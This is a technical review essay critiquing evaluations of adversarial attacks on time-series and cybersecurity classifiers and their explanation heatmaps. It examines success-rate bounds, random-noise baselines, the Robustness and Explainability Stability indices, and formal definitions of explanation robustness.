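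If the averages covered only the series that reached the target, the joint rate would be the ASR multiplied by q. On LowVar, this gives 59% to 85% for TSEF, 19% to 80% for ADV² and 0% to 44% for PGD. TSEF would still beat PGD, but it would still be unclear whether it beats ADV².

The bounds in the table also assume that the ASR and the match average cover the same set of series. This is reasonable for the three datasets shown, where every series has a reference explanation. It is doubtful for the two SeqComb datasets, because class 0 series have no planted stretches, so their masks are empty and recall is undefined. These series presumably count towards the ASR but not the match average.

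Normal heartbeats in the ECG dataset have the same problem. The number of ECG classes is also unclear. The paper's description of the data names three, its summary table lists five, and its opening example has only "normal" and "abnormal". *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), an extension of TimeX++, lists two. Even if the ASR and the match come from the same series on SeqComb and ECG, the bounds are too wide to rank the three attacks.

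### What random noise scores

In the LowVar table, random noise hardly ever produces the target label, yet its heatmaps match the mask almost as closely as TSEF's and more closely than ADV²'s. An average match of 0.786 is therefore no achievement for an attacker on this dataset. ADV²'s 0.617 is higher than PGD's 0.258, but this isn't a partial success, because harmless noise gives a closer match.

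The next table gives the same comparison for all four datasets that have a correct mask. The clean scores come from Liu and colleagues because the attack paper has no row for unattacked series.

| AUPRC with TimeX++ | Clean | Random noise | PGD | ADV² | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.947 | 0.786 | 0.258 | 0.617 | 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.847 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.533 | 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.759 | 0.452 | 0.484 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
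| ECG | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.705 | 0.713 |

On three of the four datasets, heatmaps under PGD match the mask about as well as heatmaps under random noise. This also holds for TimeX and Integrated Gradients, whose scores under PGD and noise differ by at most about 0.03 on these datasets. LowVar is the only dataset where PGD damages the heatmaps much more than noise does.

The paper presents heatmap drift as a warning sign that ordinary label attacks usually trigger and TSEF avoids. That describes the LowVar results well. On ECG, however, PGD changed 95% of the labels without targeting the heatmap, and a person checking the heatmaps against the QRS interval would have had no more warning than from random noise. An attacker there hardly needs a special method like TSEF, and this is arguably worse for anyone who relies on heatmaps to detect attacks than the problem the paper describes.

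According to the paper, PGD matches poorly because it makes small changes to nearly every reading, which spreads the attribution over the whole series. But the random noise also changes nearly every reading, and on LowVar it leaves the heatmaps mostly in place. So the direction of the changes must matter as well as their number.

The gap between the first two columns is also puzzling. On SeqComb-UV, the match falls from 0.847 on clean series to 0.471 under noise. Noise of this size may do that much damage. The budget is a tenth of each series' range, so on a heartbeat with a 1-millivolt spike, every reading can change by at least 0.1 millivolts. Alternatively, the classifier and explainer in the attack paper may have been worse than those of Liu and colleagues even before the noise was added. A row for unattacked series would have settled this.

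#### Attacks on a different explainer

The noise scores matter most for the paper's transfer test. In it, the evaluators used TSEF to design LowVar series against one classifier and explainer pair, then gave the series to another pair they had trained separately. The paper reports that TSEF beat PGD and ADV² on every score and takes this as a sign that the weakness isn't specific to one pair.

The claim that the attack transfers between models is fair for the label, since about 67% of the series still reached the target, but it isn't convincing for the heatmap. Series designed against TimeX++ had a heatmap match of 0.36 when TimeX explained them, compared with 0.63 for random noise. For series designed against TimeX and explained by TimeX++, the match was 0.42, compared with 0.79 for noise. The transferred attack therefore disturbed the heatmaps far more than noise did, when it needs to leave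 them largely unchanged.

#### How to build the baseline

The ASR in the random-noise row counts only series that reached the one target label chosen for them, so the row isn't quite a baseline for harmless noise. Each LowVar series has three possible wrong labels. If the errors caused by noise fall evenly among them, noise changed the label on about 4% of the series, rather than the 1.4% given by the ASR. A better baseline would drop every series whose label changed and average the match over the rest.

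Such a baseline would also give evaluators a better-justified threshold than the 0.5 borrowed from the ADV² study. An evaluator could add noise to each series many times, keep the copies whose label stays the same, and set the threshold at the heatmap match that 95% of them reach. A heatmap would then count as preserved if the attack changed it no more than harmless noise usually does.

The choice of match score affects the comparison too. With TimeX on LowVar, random noise has the highest AUR of any row, 0.818, compared with 0.811 for TSEF. AUR ignores everything outside the mask, so a higher AUR doesn't mean the noisy heatmaps were better overall. TSEF's AUPRC, 0.75, was clearly higher than that of random noise.

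### A high match on failed attacks

The Epilepsy test measures whether an attacker can hide a seizure. The attacks start from recordings that the classifier correctly labels as seizures, and the target label is "no seizure". With TimeX++, TSEF's match is 0.912, higher than on any other dataset. But its ASR is 0.199, so about four out of five recordings kept the correct label, and the joint rate can't be above 20%.

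Most of the 0.912 comes from those failed attacks. The recordings whose label changed can add at most 0.199 to the average, so the others must average at least (0.912 − 0.199)/0.801 = 0.89. For these others, a robust system should keep both the label and the heatmap unchanged. The recordings whose label changed could have an average match anywhere from 0.56 to 1.

PGD, which has no heatmap condition to meet, changed only 19% of the labels, so that condition isn't what limits the attack. The classifier still detects the seizure in most attempts to hide one within this budget.

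With TimeX as the explainer, the evidence for a real joint attack is much stronger. TSEF's match is 0.981 and its ASR is 0.190. Even if every failed attack had a perfect heatmap, the successful ones must have an average match of at least 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, the joint rate is between 15% and 19%. Hiding one seizure in six behind a normal-looking heatmap would be a serious problem for a hospital, but a match of 0.981 suggests a much higher success rate.

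#### The F1 column

The Epilepsy rows also help explain an inconsistency in the paper's tables. The tables report both the ASR and an F1 score that treats the attacker's target label as the correct answer. The appendix describes this F1 score as micro-averaged, which means pooling the errors of all classes before computing the score.

A micro-averaged F1 should always equal the ASR. Suppose h of n series reach their target. Each of the n − h misses is a false positive for the class that the classifier predicted and a false negative for the target class, so

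F1 = 2h / (2h + (n − h) + (n − h)) = h/n

The F1 and ASR columns differ. PGD on ECG has an F1 of 0.902 and an ASR of 0.946, while TSEF on Epilepsy with TimeX++ has an F1 of 0.165 and an ASR of 0.199.

The Epilepsy numbers fit a macro average, which computes F1 for each class and takes the mean. For "no seizure", precision is 1 and recall is 0.199, so F1 is 0.332. "Seizure" is never the target, so its F1 is 0. The mean is 0.166, almost exactly the value in the table. The same calculation for PGD gives 0.160, which matches the table.

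Class imbalance could explain the ECG difference. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks target class A and all succeed, while 10 target class B and 5 succeed, with the other 5 classified as A. The ASR is 0.95, but the macro average is 0.82 because it weights both classes equally.

The discrepancy affects how to interpret F1, but not the bounds, which use the ASR. According to the appendix, a high ASR with a low F1 is a sign of scattered, inconsistent targeting, but on Epilepsy the gap comes from a class that no attack targeted.

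### What the heatmap is compared with

The paper uses the correct mask as the reference explanation for LowVar, SeqComb and ECG. PAM and Epilepsy have no such mask, so the reference is the top 10% of the clean heatmap. An additional experiment uses attacks designed to preserve the whole clean heatmap.

These references can lead to opposite conclusions. Take an invented series of ten steps, in which steps 4 to 6 are correct. The clean heatmap ranks the steps 6, 7, 5, 4, 3, 8, 2, 9, 1, 10, from most to least important. It is a decent heatmap, but it wrongly places step 7 second. Now compare three possible heatmaps after an attack:

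| Ranking after the attack | AUPRC, correct mask | AUPRC, top 10% of clean | Spearman, whole clean heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 5, 4, 3, 8, 2, 9, 1, 10 (unchanged) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 4, 6, 7, 3, 8, 2, 9, 1, 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 6, 10, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.53 | 1.00 | −0.45 |

The second heatmap scores better against the correct mask than the unchanged one does, because the attack moved step 7 out of the top three. Comparing only the top 10% of steps, which is just step 6, can't distinguish the unchanged heatmap from the third one, where the attack reversed the order of all the other steps.

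A comparison with the correct mask therefore measures whether the heatmap looks right to an expert, not whether it stayed the same. This could explain why TSEF's match on ECG, 0.713, is higher than the 0.660 that Liu and colleagues report for clean recordings. The attack targets the QRS interval, so it can produce a heatmap that looks more medically sensible than the original. That may well be the best way to deceive a cardiologist, but a monitor that stores the clean heatmap and looks for changes would detect it more easily.

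The top 10% of the clean heatmap is closer to what such a monitor would check, but scoring against it gives credit for repeating any mistakes the explainer was already making.

Using the whole clean heatmap as the reference seems to change only the attacks' target, not how the evaluators score them. PGD doesn't use the reference, so its heatmaps are the same in both experiments. Its three match scores on Epilepsy are also identical, and a different scoring mask would probably have changed them. TSEF's match on Epilepsy fell from 0.912 to 0.766 when its target was the whole heatmap. The score compares heatmaps only against the top 10%, so this drop doesn't show how well TSEF preserved the whole heatmap. A rank correlation between the full clean and attacked heatmaps would measure that.

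In the paper's opening example, the attacker changes a normal heartbeat's label to "abnormal" and concentrates the heatmap on a region of their choice, which is yet another kind of reference. This is a dual attack in the strict sense, and the paper bases its warning about fabricated medical reasons on it. But the tables include no attacks that target arbitrary regions. They show whether an attacker can keep a heatmap on its original evidence, which may be much easier than moving it somewhere new. Zhang and colleagues tested random target shapes for ADV² on images, and a similar test would be valuable for time series.

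### When the heatmap should stay where it is

All of these scores count a heatmap that stays in place as a success for the attacker, even though a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay in place.

LowVar has the clearest cases. In classes 0 and 1, the low-variance stretch is in the same channel, with a mean of −1.5 for class 0 and 1.5 for class 1, so a classifier has to use the same readings to recognise either class. If an attack changes the label from 0 to 1 by making the classifier misjudge that mean, a good explainer should highlight the stretch before and after the attack.

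The new label would still be wrong. To turn class 0 into class 1, an attacker would have to raise each reading in the stretch by about 3. The budget allows this only if the series spans at least 30 units, which is very unlikely for signals of this size.

The objection applies to only some of the attacks. Each target is a random choice from the three wrong classes, only one of which has its quiet stretch in the same channel as the original class. If the label changes from 0 to 2 and the heatmap stays on the first channel, the heatmap is highlighting a place where class 2 has no distinctive signal. This is more suspicious, but it doesn't prove an error, since the classifier might have responded to a change there.

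Separate scores for the two groups would therefore help show how often the attack actually deceives the explainer. If TSEF's high match came mostly from pairs that share a channel, many of the explanations that seem deceptive could be correct. If the match was just as high for the other pairs, the evidence against the explainer would be much stronger.

In SeqComb-UV, classes 1, 2 and 3 all depend on the direction of two planted stretches, so a change of class from "two rising" to "one rising, one falling" leaves the evidence in the same place. In ECG, a cardiologist who changed a diagnosis from left to right bundle branch block would still point to the QRS interval.

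The extension of TimeX++ shows that changes within one region can change a label. Besides heatmaps, it produces counterfactuals, which are series altered to get a different label. It changes only the cells under its mask. On LowVar, the mask covered 17.5% of the cells on average, and 98.5% of the altered series reached the chosen class. On ECG, the figures were 8.4% and 85%. These changes can be much larger than an attacker's budget allows, so they don't show how TSEF works, but they do show that the label can change while the location stays the same.

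Explanations that cover more than location might reveal such a change. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an explainer that scores combinations of a region and a property. In its worked example on premature ventricular contractions, a type of early heartbeat, the QRS region had the largest total score on 31 of 40 abnormal beats. For one beat, the region's total was 5.70, of which 4.16 came from its raised voltage level.

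An explanation of this kind could change under attack even if the region stayed the same, for example from "the level is raised" to "the spike is wide". A cardiologist could then compare the stated property with the recording. The 40-beat example involves no attacker, and someone who can steer a heatmap might also be able to steer the property scores. But an evaluator could at least distinguish a new reading of the same evidence from an unchanged explanation.

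### Checking whether the attacked heatmap is faithful

To find out whether an unchanged heatmap is wrong, an evaluator has to test it against the classifier's behaviour on the attacked series.

The first test is to hide the highlighted readings in the attacked series and compare how far the probability of the wrong label falls with how far it falls when the same number of readings are hidden at random. When Liu and colleagues ran this test on clean PAM series, hiding a random 10% left the classifier's score at 0.98, while hiding the 10% that TimeX++ ranked highest lowered it to 0.72. If hiding the readings highlighted in an attacked heatmap lowers the probability no more than hiding random ones, the heatmap doesn't show what the wrong label depends on.

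The results here also depend on the replacement values. When these were averages, TimeX++ did better than TimeX on PAM (0.72 against 0.75, where lower is better), but when they were zeros, it did worse (0.78 against 0.75).

Hiding many readings at once can also conceal their effects. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, call this the cancel-out problem. If one reading raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, hiding both leaves it unchanged, and both look unimportant. Jang and colleagues therefore propose measures that track the change at each step as readings are hidden, instead of only the final result.

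The second experiment avoids invented replacement values by swapping readings between the clean and attacked versions of the same series. Suppose an attack raises the probability of "abnormal" from 0.05 to 0.95, while the heatmap stays on the spike at readings 80 to 100. The evaluator builds two mixed recordings, one with the attacker's changes only in the spike and one with the changes only outside it. Here are two invented results:

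| Where the attacker's changes remain | Probability of "abnormal", beat A | Probability of "abnormal", beat B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean recording) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only in readings 80 to 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Only outside readings 80 to 100 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Everywhere (attacked recording) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In beat A, the changes to the spike are enough to flip the label, so the heatmap correctly shows where the attack worked. In beat B, the changes outside the spike caused nearly all of the effect, so the heatmap misleads anyone looking for the cause. If neither mixed recording had a high probability, the changes would work only in combination, and the evaluator couldn't assign the effect to one region.

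Beat B's heatmap could still be faithful in one sense, because the classifier may also rely on parts of the recording that the attacker didn't change. The swap shows only which changes flipped the label. For example, the spike might supply most of the evidence for "abnormal", with the changes elsewhere adding just enough to flip the label. Hiding the spike would reveal this, so the two experiments are most useful together.

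Both need a comparison with the clean series. If the explainer already fails the hiding test on clean heartbeats, we can't learn much about the attack from a failure on attacked ones. The most informative measure would be the share of series on which the label is wrong, the heatmap looks preserved, and the heatmap passes the hiding test before the attack but fails it afterwards. That share can't be larger than the joint success rate, and on LowVar it could be much smaller.

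## Separate scores for label and explanation: a study of cybersecurity classifiers

Scoring labels and explanations separately is useful because one can fail while the other holds up. But when a study reports only separate averages, as the time series attack paper does for labels and heatmaps, an evaluator has to work backwards to find how often both conditions held for the same input. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) tested classifiers that detect phishing links and network intrusions, and scored their labels and explanations with two different indices. Security analysts use the label as an alert and the explanation as a guide to what to investigate.

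Each input is a row of numerical features, such as the length of a web address or the number of bytes sent over a connection.

| Dataset | Records | Features | What the classifier must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | 10,000 | 48 | Phishing addresses |
| UNSW-NB15 | 82,332 | 43 | Malicious network traffic |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 40,000 | 10 | Attacks on internet-connected devices |
| HIKARI-2021 | 20,000 | 83 | Attacks in encrypted traffic |

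Rajhans and Khawarey trained a small neural network on the first two datasets, and a random forest and an XGBoost model on all four. The random forest and XGBoost models each consist of 100 or 200 decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the address is longer than 60 characters, and the results determine the number it outputs. A random forest trains its trees independently and averages their numbers. XGBoost trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up their numbers.

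All five attacks in the study are designed to make the label wrong, without taking the explanation into account. PGD and its one-step variant FGSM need gradients, so Rajhans and Khawarey used them only on the neural network. The three attacks on trees need only the model's outputs. ZOO estimates a gradient by making tiny changes to the input, Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error, and HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label. The largest budget allows each feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

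### The two indices

The Robustness Index (RI) is the model's average accuracy under attack, over all budgets from zero to the largest:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) uses the drift D(ε), the average absolute change in a feature's attribution at budget ε:

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, over the same range

The attributions for the trees come from TreeSHAP, which *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for tree models. The version used here starts from a background record and switches its features one by one to the input's values. Each feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature switches, over all possible orders.

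Here is an invented example with four budgets and two attacks that have the same effect on accuracy:

| Budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Drift, attack 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Drift, attack 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The average accuracies in the three intervals are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45, so the RI is 0.72. For the ESI under attack 1, dividing each drift by the last one gives 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The interval averages are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.63, so the ESI is 0.37.

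Attack 2 is the same except that it doubles the drift at the largest budget. It does more damage to the explanations, but the ESI rises to 0.60 because the earlier drift is now a smaller share of the final drift. Multiplying every drift by ten would leave the ESI unchanged, so the index measures how early the drift occurs, not how large it is. If an explainer's attributions never changed, its ESI would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

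Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the ESI is relative and recommend it mainly for studying one model across budgets. However, they also use it to compare models and suggest it as a criterion for choosing one.

### What the attacks found

The ESI column uses the inputs that ZOO produced.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
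| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
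| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

On the phishing data, ZOO hardly affected XGBoost's accuracy at any budget, but the model's RI under Square Attack was 0.362. An evaluator who used only ZOO would call the model extremely robust. XGBoost's explanations were less robust to ZOO than its accuracy appeared to be, with an ESI between 0.056 and 0.159 across the four datasets.

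The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is reliable. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiments with five random seeds, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

### Why ZOO fails on a staircase

A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, then jumps. Suppose an intrusion detector gives a connection a score of 0.9 if it sent up to 500 bytes and 0.2 if it sent more. For a connection with 480 bytes, 21 more bytes would change the label. But ZOO might test 481 bytes, where the score is still 0.9, and estimate a slope of zero, which wrongly suggests that the number of bytes doesn't matter.

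When nearly all of ZOO's slope estimates are zero, its changes amount to random noise. Square Attack tries larger changes directly, without needing a slope, and some of them change the model's output.

ZOO's worse results weren't due to a lack of queries. On the phishing data, it used 980 queries per record at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 did not lower XGBoost's RI.

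Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that ZOO worked better on random forests because averaging many trees makes the output smoother. The averaged output still changes in steps, so the difference can only be in the size and spacing of those steps. Their random forests also had deeper trees. On the phishing data, the random forest trees had a maximum depth of 12, which allows 4,096 leaves per tree, while XGBoost's had a maximum depth of 6, which allows 64. More leaves can mean more thresholds for a small test change to cross. The study didn't vary the depth, so the advantage may come from deeper trees instead of from random forests as such.

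### High scores from weak attacks

This problem is well known in neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, which left them open to attacks that worked around this. Tree models also lack useful gradients, though not by design. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial fraud detection, therefore does not count the results of gradient attacks on XGBoost as evidence of robustness.

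Attacks that don't use gradients can also be weak. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) spent about six minutes per image calculating the smallest change that would fool a tree model trained on handwritten digits. Their own attack, designed for trees, needed changes about 2 times as large as this minimum, while HopSkipJump needed changes 8 times as large and another attack 14 times. If the true minimum is 0.01, HopSkipJump would need a change of about 0.08, so an evaluator who uses it with a budget of 0.05 would probably call the model robust.

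Even two attacks that give similar scores can both be too weak. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest had an RI of 0.806 under ZOO and 0.844 under HopSkipJump, but only 0.184 under Square Attack. The HopSkipJump search was short here, and label-only attacks like it can do much better. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents one that succeeded about 96% of the time against both XGBoost and a random forest on credit card applications.

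The neural network's results have a similar flaw. PGD normally beats FGSM because it takes many steps, but here it looked weaker, with an RI of 0.733 on UNSW-NB15 compared with 0.692 for FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey traced this to PGD's step size, but they mistakenly write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the largest budget, 0.3. The total is 0.1, so PGD could use at most a third of that budget, while FGSM used all of it. Their further tests fit the step-size explanation, because PGD did more damage than FGSM with steps of 0.05 or more, which are large enough to reach the full budget.

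A low score can also mislead, because the attacks may produce impossible records. A web address either has an insecure form or doesn't, but the attacks can set that feature to a value in between. They can also change the number of packets without changing the number of bytes. Some of the damage from Square Attack may therefore come from records that no real attacker could send.

Discarding the impossible records afterwards is a poor solution. On loan data, Zeng and colleagues found that this left an average of only 3.7 successful attacks. When they instead required the attack to produce valid records and change only fields that an applicant could influence, it succeeded on an average of 2,832 records with the same budget.

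### What a low ESI means

Rajhans and Khawarey used ten budgets, including zero. If the drift reaches its full size at the smallest nonzero budget and then stays constant, the ESI is 1/18, or 0.056, which is XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021. Increasing the budget from 0.033 to 0.3 therefore added almost nothing to the average drift. The score doesn't measure whether that drift was large enough to mislead an analyst.

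A step function could easily produce this pattern. If many records have values very close to a threshold, a tiny change moves them across it, and a larger change in the same direction has little further effect until it reaches another threshold.

TreeSHAP's attributions form a staircase too. As Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, show, they depend only on the side of each threshold on which the input and the background record fall. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if either of two features is positive and 0 otherwise, and the background record is (−1, −1):

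| Input | Output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−0.01, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |

A change of 0.02 in the first feature shifts half of the credit to the second, although the output stays the same. Before the change, either feature was enough to trigger the alert, but afterwards only the second is. The ESI counts the shift in credit as instability even though both TreeSHAP attributions are correct for the model.

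Some drift is also unavoidable when an attack succeeds because, as with Integrated Gradients, the attributions must change in total by at least as much as the output they explain. XGBoost's output here is in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%. If an attack lowers the output for a phishing address from 2 to −2, the 48 attributions for that address must change by a total of at least 4.

#### Are XGBoost's explanations less stable?

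XGBoost had a lower ESI than the random forest on all four datasets. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to how the models are built, and suggest that adding up many small corrections may make attributions more sensitive than averaging trees does. Adding instead of averaging can't explain the gap by itself, because a sum of 200 trees is 200 times their average, and the ESI cancels constant factors. The trees themselves would have to differ, and in this study they also differed in depth.

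The ranking is much less certain than the gap between ZOO and Square Attack. The ranking held for all five seeds on UNSW-NB15, four on both the phishing data and HIKARI-2021, and three on NF-ToN-IoT. When Rajhans and Khawarey recalculated the ESI with Square Attack, XGBoost still had the lower score on the phishing data (0.117 against 0.230) and UNSW-NB15 (0.155 against 0.184). The two models tied on NF-ToN-IoT, and the order reversed on HIKARI-2021 (0.176 against 0.093).

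They explain the reversal as a side effect of the ESI's formula, because XGBoost's actual drift on HIKARI-2021 was about ten times the random forest's. But the two drifts are in different units, since XGBoost's attributions are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in probability equals about 0.4 in log-odds near 50%, and more as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Much of the tenfold difference could therefore come from the units.

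*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) provides better evidence that random forests have steadier explanations, using several measures of stability on another intrusion dataset. XGBoost kept the order and direction of its attributions fairly well, but its top features changed more often than the random forest's and its scores moved more. However, explaining 5,000 records with TreeSHAP took 701 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost.

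### The case for separate scores

Separate scores show which output failed. In an earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey concluded that label and explanation failures occur together. They tested only neural networks, and their evidence was that the features with the most influence on the model's error also tended to have the least stable attributions. The XGBoost results show that labels can stay stable while attributions drift.

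A single joint success rate could hide attacks that change the explanation but not the label. Suppose an evaluator counts only attacks that change the label and preserve the explanation. ZOO almost never changed XGBoost's label on the phishing data, so its joint rate would be close to zero and the system would look safe. An analyst could still get a correct phishing alert with an explanation that points to the wrong part of the address.

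The pattern extends beyond trees and security. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that attacks substantially shifted SHAP attributions while a standard measure of prediction quality stayed within a few percentage points of its clean value.

Another advantage is that neither index requires gradients. The RI needs only predictions, and the ESI needs only attributions, so evaluators can use both on the tree models that many companies rely on for tabular data.

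Separate scores would also help to judge defences. When Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on the phishing data with examples from Square Attack, its RI under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. They don't report the retrained model's ESI, so it is unclear whether the defence also made the explanations more stable.

### What two averages leave out

The RI and the ESI can't show how often both outputs failed on the same record. Rajhans and Khawarey computed the RI on up to 300 records and the ESI on 256 others. The bounds for the time series results don't apply here because the ESI isn't an average of per-record scores with a fixed scale.

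The phishing result for XGBoost under ZOO is a partial exception because almost every label stayed correct. If the two samples are similar, most of the drift must have come from correctly labelled records. Under Square Attack, many labels changed, so the drift could have come mainly from those records, where some drift is unavoidable, or from records that kept their labels.

Tolay avoids this ambiguity by checking the label and the explanation on the same record. He keeps an altered record only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence in an attack changes by no more than 0.05. Every explanation score therefore measures a change that did not show up in the label. However, his test doesn't search for the changes that would damage the explanation most.

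Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that ZOO may not be the attack that causes the most drift, but Square Attack, which they used as a check, also targets the label. On XGBoost, ZOO's changes are close to random noise, so the ESI mostly measures how explanations respond to noise. A prediction-preserving attack could cause much more drift, and the ESI might even rise, as attack 2 in the example shows.

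The index is even less suited to explanation-preserving attacks, because it counts the unchanged attributions that such an attacker wants as a strength.

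## Formal definitions of robustness for both outputs, and training to meet them

The ESI gives a better score when the attribution is unchanged, whether or not the label has changed. To avoid this, a definition of robustness has to specify which pairs of inputs should get similar attributions, and how similar. In his dissertation, Noppel develops twelve such definitions, extending the hierarchy he published with Wressnegger, and tests how well training can protect both the predictions and the explanations of an image classifier.

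In his notation, F(x) is the label of input x, h(x) is its attribution, and x̃ is the altered input. The distance between two inputs is d_X, and the distance between two attributions is d_E.

### Three attacks as minimisation problems

Each attacker looks for an x̃ that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

| Attack | Label term | Attribution term |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | L(F(x̃), y) | alter_h(h(x̃)) |
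| Explanation-preserving | alter_F(F(x̃)) | d_E(h(x̃), h(x)) |
| Dual | alter_F(F(x̃)) | alter_h(h(x̃)) |

L is small when the classifier still gives the correct label y. The two "alter" terms are small when the output has changed in the way the attacker wants.

For the attribution, alter_h can take three forms. A targeted attack uses d_E(h(x̃), r), the distance to one fixed heatmap r. An untargeted attack uses 1/d_E(h(x̃), h(x)), which shrinks as the heatmap moves away from the clean one. A semitargeted attack uses d_E(h(x̃), μ(h(x), x)), where μ computes a separate target for each input, for example by swapping high and low scores. Noppel counts all three as dual attacks if the label also changes, which is broader than the strict sense, where the attacker chooses both outputs.

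The explanation-preserving attacker also needs a reference explanation. Noppel argues for using the heatmap that a normally trained model would produce, because a heatmap that matches a known correct mask may look unusual for that model and reveal the attack. This is an argument against using correct masks as the reference, as the time series attack did.

### Twelve definitions

Every definition requires that, for any pair of inputs x and x̃ that meets a restriction, the two attributions meet a constraint. The rows below give the restrictions, and the columns give the constraints. T is the largest heatmap change the evaluator will tolerate, and K limits how fast the heatmap may change.

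| Pairs covered | Equal: h(x) = h(x̃) | Similar: d_E(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ T | Lipschitz: d_E(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ K × d_X(x, x̃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every input has the same heatmap | No two heatmaps differ by more than T | Heatmaps differ by at most K times as much as the inputs |
| Same label: F(x) = F(x̃) | Each class has one heatmap | Heatmaps within a class differ by at most T | The limit K holds within each class |
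| Local: d_X(x, x̃) ≤ ε | Neighbouring inputs have the same heatmap | Neighbours' heatmaps differ by at most T | The limit K holds between neighbours |
| Local and same label | Neighbours with the same label have the same heatmap | Heatmaps of such neighbours differ by at most T | The limit K holds between such neighbours |

Noppel also lets one heatmap be multiplied by a positive constant before the comparison. This is unnecessary if all heatmaps already have the same scale, which we assume in the rest of this section.

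He dismisses three of the definitions as too strict to be useful. They require one heatmap for all inputs, one heatmap per class, or heatmaps that are all within T of each other. The early attacks on image classifiers tested the similarity definition in the last row, since they made small changes to the images and kept the label.

None of the twelve definitions restricts the predicted label, so a classifier whose label flips under tiny changes to the input meets all of them if its explainer always returns the same heatmap.

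A system can also meet a definition around one input x, with x fixed and only x̃ varying. An attack study tests only this weaker property, and only at the inputs it uses. It can be impossible to extend the result to all inputs. Noppel gives a case in which the system is robust around each of two points, but at different radii, and no single radius above zero works for both.

### Which definitions imply which

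Some of these definitions imply others. A definition that covers all neighbours also covers neighbours with the same label. Equal heatmaps are always similar and satisfy any Lipschitz limit. A local Lipschitz limit of K also implies local similarity with T = Kε, because neighbours are at most ε apart. For example, with K = 5 and ε = 0.02, their heatmaps can differ by at most 0.1.

It is less obvious that a Lipschitz limit between neighbours everywhere implies the same limit for all pairs, however far apart. To prove it, take two heartbeats x and x̃ at a distance of 3ε, and place two recordings a and b between them so that each step from x to a to b to x̃ has length ε. The local limit applies to every step, so the heatmap changes by at most Kε each time. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is no longer than the three steps together:

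d_E(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ Kε + Kε + Kε = K × d_X(x, x̃)

Longer distances just need more steps. The proof requires a and b to be possible inputs, which works for voltages but not for data such as words, where there may be no possible input in between.

If neighbours always have the same heatmap, then the same chain shows that a and b do too, as does every other recording that a chain of small steps can reach. Requiring that small changes never alter the heatmap, at any input, therefore means requiring a heatmap that doesn't depend on the input.

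The chain breaks if the definition covers only pairs of inputs with the same label. A chain between two normal heartbeats may pass through an abnormal recording, and the definition doesn't limit how much the heatmap changes on entering or leaving the abnormal region.

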